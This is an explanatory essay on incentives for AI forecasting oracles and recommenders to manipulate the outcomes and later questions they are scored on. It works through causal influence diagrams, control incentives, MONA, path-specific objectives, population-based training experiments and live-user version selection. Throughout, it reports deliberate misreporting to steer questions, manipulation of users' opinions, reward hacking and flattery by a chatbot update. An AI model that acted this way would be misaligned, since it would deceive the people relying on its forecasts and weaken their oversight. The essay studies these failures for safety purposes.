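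The same setting shows how large such misreports can be. Write f(p) for the probability of the event after people have read the forecast *p*, and f′(p) for how fast that probability rises with the forecast. If the highest-scoring report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The report's error is the strength of its influence times its distance from 50%. If each extra percentage point in the report adds 0.2 points to the probability, and the best report is 80%, the error is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, so the true probability after publication is 74%.

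Changing the scoring rule helps only in some cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that developers can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. The penalty for a given error must then vary enormously with the probability. An error near one half might cost a human forecaster a few cents, while the same error near two thirds might cost millions of dollars. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

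Changing the training procedure can work better. Suppose developers repeatedly collect outcomes and then fit the forecasts to them, treating the outcomes as given. Oesterheld and colleagues find that, under suitable conditions, the forecasts converge to ones that match what happens after publication. Christiano accepted in the contest discussion that ordinary training would converge this way, and asked why that would be bad. In the bank example, the procedure ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. The final forecast is honest, and no system has chosen the bank run to score well, but the bank's fate depends on where training started.

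Armstrong and O'Rourke's design scores only answers that nobody reads, which also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions. But it still needs per-question scoring because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, an oracle that also counts its scores on later questions could distort its answers to get questions it prefers.

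## Reading the incentive off a causal diagram

The calculations so far used invented probabilities, such as a 99% chance that the granary holds a week's supply. Developers of a real system will rarely have such numbers, but they may know which things can affect which. A causal influence diagram records only these relationships, which are often enough to tell whether a system could gain by steering.

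### Nodes and arrows

The diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for something that can turn out in more than one way. A decision node is the system's choice, which for an oracle is an answer. Reward nodes, usually called utility nodes in the literature, are the numbers that the system's objective adds up. All other nodes are chance nodes, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the question an official asks.

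The arrows in a causal diagram never form a loop. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, so changing X from outside might change Y. Everitt and colleagues, whose 2019 paper is the source of the bankruptcy example, explain this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm can lead the security company to call. Setting off the alarm by hand may cause a call but does not cause a burglary, even though a ringing alarm is evidence of one.

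Arrows into a decision node show what the system can observe when it chooses. The diagram leaves out the policy, and the analyst works out what the best policy could exploit.

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. If no directed path leads from X to Y, changing X cannot change Y. If there is one, changing X may change Y, but the diagram does not show by how much. Calculating the size of the effect requires adding probabilities, and many different sets of probabilities fit the same diagram.

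### One question

Everitt and colleagues draw a question-answering system with four nodes: the query, the answer, the world state and the reward. The system sees the query, so an arrow runs from the query to the answer. People read the answer and act on it, so another runs from the answer to the world state. Whether the answer is correct depends on the query, the answer and the world state, so all three have arrows to the reward.

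In 2019 they defined a system as having an intervention incentive on a variable if it would gain from setting that variable at will. The test is to delete the arrows into the decision from any observations that cannot improve it, then look for a directed path from the variable to a reward. Both the world state and the query have such a path. The system would score higher if it could replace the query with an easier one, but it answers after the query has arrived, so it cannot.

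Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, saw this as a shortcoming. On the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. They defined a control incentive instead, which covers only what the system can influence through its decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call it an instrumental control incentive and prove that a diagram with one decision permits it on a variable exactly when there is a directed path of this form:

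decision → … → variable → … → reward

The query fails this test because no arrow leads from the answer back to it. The reward passes trivially, and the world state passes because it lies on the path answer → world state → reward, which is how a self-fulfilling prediction earns reward.

The older incentive is still useful as a warning, because if a second question follows, the first answer may be able to change it.

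### What the definition compares

Let U be the sum of the rewards that count, and let *d* be a decision the system could have made instead. Write X_d for the value that X would have taken after *d*. Then U_{X_d} is the total the system would get if X took that value while the actual decision went on affecting everything else as before. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some situation and some alternative *d* give

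E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take into account what the system has observed.

In the rain example, suppose that 0.6 and 0.9 are the only possible reports, and that for now the convoy leaves either way, so the report changes only which question comes next. Without discounting, a cumulative scorer reports 0.9 and expects 0.67 + 0.9901 = 1.6601. If we keep the report at 0.9 but replace Tuesday's question with the one that would have followed a report of 0.6 (the coin toss about the convoy), the expected total falls to 0.67 + 0.75 = 1.42, so there is a control incentive on the second question. A per-question scorer reports 0.6 and expects 0.76 on Monday. Changing Tuesday's question doesn't affect that reward, so there is no control incentive.

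Either side may be larger, so the definition also covers effects that lower the reward. A system could gain by avoiding those effects.

The proof of the path test has two parts. First, if no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d is the same as X, and if no path leads from X to a reward, changing X does not change U. Either way, the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. Second, any diagram that has the path can be given probabilities that produce an incentive. For example, suppose the system chooses 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and the reward equals the last value. The best policy chooses 1, and setting X to 0 would lower the reward from 1 to 0. Therefore, no test based only on the arrows can rule out more cases than this one.

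### Two questions

The diagram for studying steering connects two copies of the one-question diagram. The questions are Q₁ and Q₂, the answers are A₁ and A₂, and the scores are R₁ and R₂. W₁ and W₂ are the parts of the world that settle the two outcomes. The official reads the first answer before choosing the next question, so there is an arrow from A₁ to Q₂. People also act on that answer in ways that affect later events, so there is an arrow from A₁ to W₂. Monday's events can affect Tuesday's and prompt new questions, so W₁ has arrows to W₂ and Q₂. The system can see its own record, so there is an arrow from A₁ to A₂.

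The path test handles one decision at a time. To apply it to the first answer, we assume that the system will answer the second question honestly, whatever that question is, which makes A₂ an ordinary chance node. The table gives one path for each variable that has a control incentive.

| Variable | When both scores count | When only the first score counts |
|---|---|---|
| First question, Q₁ | none | none |
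| First world state, W₁ | A₁ → W₁ → R₁ | A₁ → W₁ → R₁ |
| First score, R₁ | A₁ → R₁ | A₁ → R₁ |
| Second question, Q₂ | A₁ → Q₂ → R₂ | none |
| Second answer, A₂ | A₁ → Q₂ → A₂ → R₂ | none |
| Second world state, W₂ | A₁ → W₂ → R₂ | none |
| Second score, R₂ | A₁ → Q₂ → R₂ | none |

Under cumulative scoring, the first answer has a control incentive on everything except the first question. Dropping R₂ from the first answer's objective removes four of the six incentives, including the one on the second question. The ministry can still score the second answer and use that score to train it, as long as the score does not count towards the first answer. The arrows between the questions and the world stay the same, so the official still reacts to Monday's report, but the system no longer gains from the reaction.

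The incentive to influence W₁ remains because the first score depends on W₁. This is the incentive to give a bread forecast that sets off panic buying. The rain question creates no such incentive because its diagram has no arrow from A₁ to W₁.

The table also shows why fixing the questions in advance is not enough under cumulative scoring. Fixing them removes the arrows into Q₂ but leaves the path A₁ → W₂ → R₂.

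### Longer runs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove a similar result for runs of any length. MONA is a training method that rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's advance judgement of its usefulness, and ignores all later rewards. In their notation, action aᵢ affects state sᵢ, which determines the reward rᵢ and leads to the next state, and so on until the last step, T. Their Theorem 3.1 compares the incentives when the system chooses aᵢ:

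- Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a control incentive on every state from sᵢ to s_T and every reward from rᵢ to r_T.
- MONA gives a control incentive on sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval reward at step *i*, but not on any later state or reward.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the proof follows the path aᵢ → sᵢ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ, which exists for every step *j* from *i* onward. Under MONA, the objective for aᵢ does not include the later rewards or anything they affect. The state sᵢ corresponds to W₁ in the two-question diagram, so the incentive to influence the present outcome remains too. An AI could also gain by misleading the overseer about how useful its action will be.

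The theorem does not rule out harmful long-term behaviour, because the action that scores best now may also happen to set up a later gain. If the official asked the granary question after a report of 0.6 instead of 0.9, an honest system rewarded per question would get the easy question by luck. Shortening the horizon does not always lower the total reward either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give a small decision problem in which a system that optimises one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91. They consider finding a harmful long-term strategy by accident much less dangerous than searching for one. This seems right, since a strategy that people have not noticed is unlikely to turn up by chance.

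### What a diagram leaves open

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. The path A₁ → Q₂ → R₂ exists even if Monday's answer can only replace a question at 0.3 with one at 0.7, which gains nothing under the squared rule. Everitt and colleagues accept that their graphical tests can overestimate incentives in this way. They cite Meek's 1995 result that almost all probability distributions produce a dependence wherever a causal graph permits one, and they expect something similar to hold for incentives.

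If so, exact ties like this one are rare, and the larger problem is that the diagram doesn't show how large an incentive is. The same diagram fits a misreport that gains 0.15 over two days and one that gains 0.00014. Developers who want to know whether an incentive matters still have to estimate scores.

A control incentive also does not show what a particular system is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes it from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. A control incentive depends on whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable, but an actual system may be far from optimal. It may also have learned its behaviour without representing the reward. In that case, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, an incentive that does not enter the system's decision problem has no effect on what it does.

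Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, defend the method even for systems that no longer receive rewards. Developers often freeze a system's parameters and stop scoring it after training. The diagram then includes a reward that the system no longer receives, but it can still predict behaviour if the system acts as though it were optimising the reward it had in training. This is a big assumption, and the diagram's predictions are only as reliable as the claim that training produced something close to an optimiser of that reward.

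The result can also depend on assumptions about later decisions. The two-question analysis assumed that the system answers the second question honestly. If it will instead answer 50% to every second question, it scores 0.75 under the squared rule whatever the question and outcome, so it gains nothing by changing the question, even though the path remains in the diagram.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that a single-decision diagram can also represent the choice of a whole policy. Here, that decision would have arrows to both answers. If developers then compare policies by their total scores, R₂ counts again, and the path through A₁ and Q₂ returns. So whether per-question scoring removes the incentive depends on what the training procedure selects between and which scores it uses.

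Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger assumption than including it, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, while a missing arrow means that it does not. Designers can easily overlook a way for one thing to affect another. Everitt and colleagues mention that in one version of *Super Mario*, a carefully chosen sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which could in principle let a system change its own score. Few people drawing a diagram of the game would have included an arrow for this effect.

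The two-question diagram also has a questionable omission, because it assumes that the first outcome is settled before the system gives its second answer. If Tuesday's answer can still make Monday's bread forecast come true, the diagram needs a path from A₁ through Q₂ and A₂ to R₁, with W₁ split into an earlier and a later state to avoid a loop. This path creates a control incentive on the second question even when only the first score counts.

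The incentives a diagram shows also depend on how finely it divides the world. With a single node for the whole world state, per-question scoring would appear to leave an incentive to influence everything, including what the second question is about. Separate nodes for W₁ and W₂ show that the incentive covers only what settles the first outcome. Steering is also awkward to draw because the second question determines which facts matter for the second score, and these diagrams handle changes of structure badly. So W₂ has to include the facts behind every question the official might ask. A decision tree could show each question on its own branch, but it would soon become very large.

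Finally, the system's model of the world may differ from the diagram its designers drew. If a system trained on historical records has learned that its answers never affect later questions, and it plans with that model, it will not try to influence those questions even under cumulative scoring, although the designers' diagram contains the path. Another system might discover a path that the designers left out. The diagrams also assume that a system reasons about what its decision causes. A system that treats its answer as evidence about what similar systems will answer might expect a gain even where the diagram has no arrow.

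### Cutting one path and keeping the rest

Dropping R₂ removes every incentive to raise the second score, including good ones. Suppose Monday's answer can include a request to repair a river gauge, and the new readings would raise the expected score on the convoy question from 0.75 to 0.91. Per-question scoring gives the first answer no credit for that improvement. A better reward would keep the second score but exclude gains that come from changing the question.

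A content recommender that maximises clicks can gain by changing users' opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. A commenter on a later discussion gives an example with five posts, in which the user leaves at the first link they don't click. The user clicks each cat post with probability 0.5. They click the first panda post with probability 0.4, and clicking it changes their opinion, so they then click every later panda post. Showing pandas therefore yields 2 expected clicks, and showing cats yields about 0.97. If the reward ignores the change of opinion, showing pandas counts for only about 0.66 expected clicks, so the system shows cats.

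Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this into a general method. Developers first name the delicate parts of the world, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate influence could easily harm. They then choose a default action, perhaps what a trusted policy would do. The system's objective for an action *a* is, apart from a constant,

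U_{π, Z_ā, a}

This is the total reward after action *a* if the system later follows policy π but the delicate variables Z take the values they would have taken after the default action ā. In the corresponding diagram, no path leads from the action to Z, so there is no control incentive on Z. The total still includes the action's effects on reward along all other paths.

In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. If the person's position is delicate and the objective holds it fixed, the short route appears to earn nothing, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. Likewise, an oracle trained this way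 could still respond to whatever question actually arrived.

The ministry example shows that the method depends heavily on which variables developers treat as delicate. In the original story, a report of 0.9 makes the official cancel the convoy. Suppose the default report is 0.6 and developers treat only the second question as delicate. The objective then evaluates both reports as if the official would ask whether the convoy will arrive on time. After a report of 0.9 the convoy never leaves, so the answer is certainly no, and the system expects a perfect second score. Its total is 0.67 + 1 = 1.67, compared with 1.51 for honesty. The incentive to misreport remains, but it now runs through W₂ instead of Q₂. If developers also hold the convoy's departure at its default, the misreport scores only 0.67 + 0.75 = 1.42, which is less than honesty. Requesting a new gauge still adds 0.16, provided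 that developers have not treated the gauge as delicate.

Choosing what belongs on that list is partly a moral decision, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, they treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly win loyal users by recommending well. The method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. As intended, it did not appreciably change how loyalty shifted between types of user. But for an oracle, changing which people come back is a form of question steering, so loyalty would have to go on the list.

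The main objection to the method is that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm. In the simulation, preferences continued to drift because simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Similarly, an official who overreacts to forecasts will overreact even to honest ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that stability seems hard to prove.

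Estimating the objective is difficult as well. Testing an answer shows only its combined effects. Over multiple steps, an answer can change a state that affects later rewards through both paths that count and paths that do not, and experiments cannot in general separate the two. Developers need either a simulation in which they can hold the delicate variables fixed or further assumptions about how the world works. They also need to observe the delicate variables at least partly, which is hard if these are people's beliefs.

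Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that a system may continue to manipulate people even after its designers have cut the causal path that rewards manipulation. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. Designers might try to prevent this by having the system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. The ranking and the skill always change together, so the data contain no player with the new skill and the old ranking. The system can therefore fit the data equally well by predicting purchases from skill alone, and then it promotes the mace as before. A question about a convoy that never left is similar because the objective depends on a combination of events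 that the ministry's records would not contain.

In the comments, one of the researchers behind the control incentive agreed that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive over it, and said that they had added the word "instrumental" for this reason. A reply defending the post said that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the system can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. This criticism seems fair for objectives estimated from ordinary data, but it is weaker where developers can simulate the missing combinations.

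Armstrong and Gorman point to a way around the problem, which is to base the comparison on a random future event that the system's decision cannot affect. The ministry could sometimes draw Tuesday's question by lot from a list written in advance, and count Tuesday's score towards Monday's answer only on those occasions. The records would then contain real examples of what happens when Monday's answer has no effect on the next question. Monday's answer could still affect the events the question is about, so the list would have to be limited to matters like rainfall.

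## Whether training finds the incentive

A path in a causal diagram shows that a system could gain by influencing a later question. Whether training will produce a system that does so depends on the learning algorithm and on what else developers do with its results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on very small learners. Learners trained only for immediate reward usually behaved as intended. When the researchers added a slower process that copied the best scorers, many learners began to give up immediate reward for later reward, although the reward had not changed.

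### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a system receives. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. A news recommender can cause it by driving some users away or by changing what the others like, and an oracle causes it whenever an answer changes later questions. The shift may be harmless or even the purpose of the system, as when a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. A larger literature on "performative prediction" covers the same loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as two repeating steps, in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data.

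A system can cause such a shift without steering. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a model would score higher if it memorised the answers to its final test, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

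It is hard to tell from a learner's behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden from it. Even when an incentive is revealed, the learner may fail to pursue it because the learner is too weak, has trained too little or was unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A guess that makes the next target easier

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, both with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the first number was above 0.5, in which case the second is exactly zero. The learner receives no other information, so the most accurate guess for each number is always 0.

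A guess of *g* for a target with mean zero and variance *v* has an expected squared error of

v + g²

Guessing just above 0.5 for the first target therefore adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes σ² from the loss at the next step. Like the overstated rain forecast, this guess is a worse answer now that makes the next question easier. With a discount factor of γ, it lowers the total discounted loss when γσ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 expects a loss of 2 per step, while one that always guesses just above 0.5 for the first target expects about 1.25 from the second step onwards.

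Ordinary gradient descent should ignore this opportunity, because it adjusts the guess using only the error at the current step. The slope of g² is 2g, so on average each adjustment moves the guess g back towards 0, regardless of how the guess affects the next target. As expected, the plain learners passed the test.

### A repeated choice between cooperating and defecting

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. The agent's reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

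| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1, so cooperating gives a higher total if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so an agent passes their test by defecting, which makes the names "cooperate" and "defect" confusing here.

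The agent cannot see its previous choice, and its whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting. Let *p* be its probability of cooperating now and p′ its probability of cooperating one step earlier. Its expected reward is

p′ − p/2 − ½

An algorithm that treats the previous step as fixed will lower *p*, because cooperating now only reduces its reward. But if a learner keeps the same policy for a while, *p*′ equals *p*, and its expected reward is (*p* − 1)/2, which is highest when it always cooperates. Comparing whole learners by their rewards therefore favours cooperation, while adjusting each learner for its immediate reward discourages it.

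### Adding an outer loop

Population-based training compares several learners that train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. In both tests, the outer loop compared learners only by their performance on the last step before copying.

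Plain learners almost never picked up the hidden incentive, but learners in large populations with population-based training often did. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to sacrifice present reward, which the outer loop of population-based training then copies. Learners also picked up the incentive more often when the outer loop acted more frequently.

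The same problem could arise with the ministry's forecaster. Suppose each province has its own version of the system. Developers train every version per question, and once a month they overwrite the worst versions with the best. In the earlier two-day example, a version that overstates rain to get the granary question averages about 0.83 a day, while an honest version averages 0.755. The monthly comparison therefore favours overstating rain, even though the daily training counts only the current score.

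Making the outer loop look at a single step doesn't necessarily fix this. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even when copying happened after every step. In their illustration, five learners all cooperate and earn 0 until one defects. Because it cooperated on the previous step, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. At the next step the first defector earns −0.5 and its copy earns 0.5, so the outer loop overwrites the first defector with its copy. If nothing else changes, both then earn −0.5 while the cooperators still earn 0, and within a few steps copies of the cooperators replace both defectors.

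A single-step score can thus reward earlier sacrifices, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before. To separate this effect from that of a longer horizon, the researchers tried an outer loop that adjusts the learners to raise their total reward over the last T steps. The learners then cooperated only when T was above 1. So a longer horizon in the outer loop is enough to reveal the incentive, but population-based training can also reveal it even with a single-step score, because past and present behaviour are correlated.

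### Cooperation without an outer loop

The correlation can cause failures in a single learner too. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With γ at 0, the estimate is the average immediate reward that followed the action. The learner picked the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise. In 3 of the 5 runs they show, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

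If each choice followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But the learner mostly cooperates when it was already cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects when it was already defecting, which earns −0.5. Whenever its estimated reward for defecting rises above its estimate for cooperating, it starts to defect, earns −0.5 several times, and the estimate falls again. In the failing runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07.

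According to the appendix, the researchers got this result only by giving the learner an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for −0.5 and starting it as though it had just cooperated. Even then, only 10 of 30 runs failed, and without this preparation the learner always learned to defect. Some failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect frequent failures.

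The same mistake can occur in a forecasting system. If the system overstates rain for weeks and gets easy questions as a result, its average score in those weeks will be high. A learning method that does not account for the change in questions may then credit the high score to the overstatement.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a crude model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts what the user will click, and the site puts one article at the top. Users of that type become more loyal to the site the more they like the top article, so the mix of visitors changes. Users of that type also become a little more interested in the article's topic. The network is trained only to predict the current click.

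The experiment compared 20 networks with and without population-based training, over 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the networks that predicted clicks most accurately. Accuracy rose faster with this training, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the remaining visitors were usually of a single type.

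Faster learning could itself explain faster change, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. They may be right, but accuracy is a poor measure of a learner's strength in this model. A site with only one type of visitor is easier to predict, so high accuracy may be partly a result of the shift.

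The model has some shift in every case because the designers wrote it into the rules. The outer loop changes only the speed and amount. The results also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) analyses a related process that needs no outer loop over models. Groups that get accurate predictions grow, badly served groups shrink, and each retrained model then learns from the users who remain. An oracle's developers could see the same decline in difficult questions even if the oracle had no incentive to cause it.

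### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and move to a different copy at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner benefits. In the repeated-choice test, the p′ in a learner's expected reward then comes from the learner that was previously in that environment. Cooperating lowers a learner's own reward by 0.5 and helps a competitor, so the outer loop no longer selects for cooperation. There must be more environments than steps between the outer loop's rounds of copying. Otherwise, before the outer loop compares scores, a learner could return to an environment it had improved.

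Rotation reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of plain training. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in all 30 runs. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news recommender, rotation did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it mainly made learning worse without population-based training. The copies of the site start with the same users but become less alike over time, so a recommendation that suits one copy may not suit the next. The ministry could rotate its forecasters among provinces every morning, but this would probably work best while the provinces were still similar. Rotation would also make forecasters that need weeks of local experience much less useful.

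### Tests on language models

All of these learners are tiny. The two tests each train one or two numbers, and the recommender's network has a single layer of 100 hidden units. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tests on large language models, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) repeats a different set of toy safety tests on language models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a game meant to reward completing laps, the models learned to move back and forth over one tile that gave a reward, so training can lead a language model to pursue an unintended incentive. But the gain comes within a single episode, so the result doesn't show whether an outer loop would reveal an incentive that reaches across episodes. The models also settled on the nearest reward before exploring alternatives, which if anything makes them less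 likely to discover that giving up reward now can bring more later.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of outer-loop selection. Each population had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every arithmetic answer. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged 1 unit per token (a short piece of text). Bankrupt agents left the market, and reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced theirs.

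Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. In the market that charged for tokens, it fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Accuracy rose to 67% in a control condition without selection, although that change was not statistically significant. This suggests that rewording alone may explain part of the first market's gain, but it can't explain the second market's decline.

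No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. Selection also acted on balances accumulated over several rounds. An agent using the initial average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units per round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. A population of language models can therefore adapt to a total over several questions even when no individual model is trying to raise it. However, selection changed the instructions, not the model's parameters. Pilgrim and colleagues show that this kind of outer loop is powerful, but no answer in their experiment affected a later question, so selection could not favour steering.

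Population-based training is still rare for language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, used it to train groups of eight models on puzzles, mathematics and tool use. It beat eight independent training runs with the same computing budget on all four benchmarks. The outer loop compared models on a fixed validation set, so copying the best scorer does not reward models for influencing which tasks come later. The same is true of scoring candidates on the same recorded questions. The danger in Krueger's tests came from comparing learners in environments that their own earlier behaviour had changed.

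### Choosing versions by what users do

Companies make comparisons of that kind when they test new versions on live users. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a checkpoint (a saved state of a model) within one training run and accepting changes over successive rounds of development. Both are outer loops if the results determine which behaviour is kept. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) names economic competition and population-based training as pressures that could favour predictions because of their effects on the world.

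*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes how they trained and tested a model that suggests edits to programmers. Reinforcement learning grades individual responses. The developers save a checkpoint every 100 steps and screen the checkpoints with 19 important test cases, larger benchmarks and internal trials. Checkpoints that pass go to randomly chosen users for 5 to 14 days. The developers then compare totals per user, such as suggestions accepted and dismissed, as well as the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two different days.

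Those totals include the effects of one suggestion on the next. An accepted edit changes the code and so what the programmer needs next, and an annoying suggestion may make the programmer ignore later ones. A version that made its users' work easier to predict could do better in such a test, even though training graded each response separately. The Microsoft teams report no sign of this. They also require that a new version not significantly worsen several other measures, such as how much accepted code users keep. These checks would catch some forms of steering but not all.

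Meta's social chatbots have a similar gap between training and selection. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained each version on single replies to fixed conversation histories. They then gave it to a random group of users for seven days and measured how regularly people used it and how much active users used it. Of eight versions released after the public launch, seven improved on both measures. The exception, version 12, got unusually high scores from the model that rated its replies, but use among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers responded by limiting how far later versions could raise that score, so the week-long test affected training as well as the choice of version.

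An outer loop at OpenAI let through a model update that the company then had to withdraw. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company chose a handful of updates to its GPT-4o model from many candidates and tested them on users. Users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, but staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought it was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company launched the update because of positive signals from users and began withdrawing it three days later.

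The episode shows that a company can select a version of a chatbot partly because it brings users back, and that this can outweigh its staff's doubts about the answers. It does not demonstrate Krueger's effect, however. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the training reward, which probably encouraged the flattery before anyone compared versions. People may also return to a chatbot because its answers are good.

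Selection among a few versions is also much weaker than selection in the large test populations. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Small gains can still add up over many releases. Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions, and each new one learned partly from conversations its predecessor attracted.

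Before the public launch, Meta used a rough equivalent of context swapping. Its annotators compared two versions within the same conversation, and each turn continued from one version's reply, chosen at random. A reply that made the next turn easier therefore helped both versions equally. Companies could do the same with live users by randomly choosing a version for each message. But they could not use that test to learn which version brings people back the next day, because every user would have talked to every version.

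## Where an episode has to end

Rotating learners between environments works because the benefit of an easier next step goes to a different learner. Per-question scoring should protect a single system in a similar way, by ending the episode after every answer. But developers cannot end an episode just by declaring that it is over. The boundary has to meet two conditions:

- The score on an answer becomes final before the answer can affect anything outside the system that could in turn affect that score.
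- No later score counts towards the answer.

Per-question scoring meets the condition about later scores by definition, but it does not guarantee the condition about timing, which is hard to meet when a question concerns the distant future.

### A January forecast scored in March

Suppose that on 10 January the official asks whether the mountain road will be open on 31 March. The scoring window, the time between an answer and its final score, is 80 days. The official asks one question a day, so the system answers 79 other questions before the score for its 10 January answer is final. Developers train each answer only on its own score, under the squared rule.

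If nobody does anything, the road has a 60% chance of being open. When the system reports less than 80%, the official decides to ship grain by sea and asks in February whether the port will be free of ice. When it reports 80% or more, the official decides to use the road and asks whether next week's inspection will find cracks in its oldest bridge. The honest answer to the bridge question is 50%. On hearing it, the official reinforces the bridge, which raises the road's chance of being open to 95%.

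| January report | February question | Chance that the road is open | Expected January score | Expected February score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Will the port be free of ice? (99%) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.9901 |
| 0.95 | Will inspectors find cracks? (50%) | 0.95 | 0.9525 | 0.75 |

Per-question scoring favours the report of 0.95 because it raises the January score by about 0.19. The report raises that score only by changing what the official asks in February, so it counts as question steering even though no February score counts towards the January answer. Cumulative scoring without discounting would favour the report of 0.60, which has a total of about 1.75, compared with 1.70 for the report of 0.95. In this case, switching from cumulative to per-question scoring would create the incentive to steer. The earlier finding that steering gains nothing when only the present question counts therefore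 depends on the present score being final before later questions can affect it.

In February, the system answers the bridge question honestly, and the official's sensible reaction makes the January forecast come true. Both January reports are accurate once the official has reacted, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal the steering.

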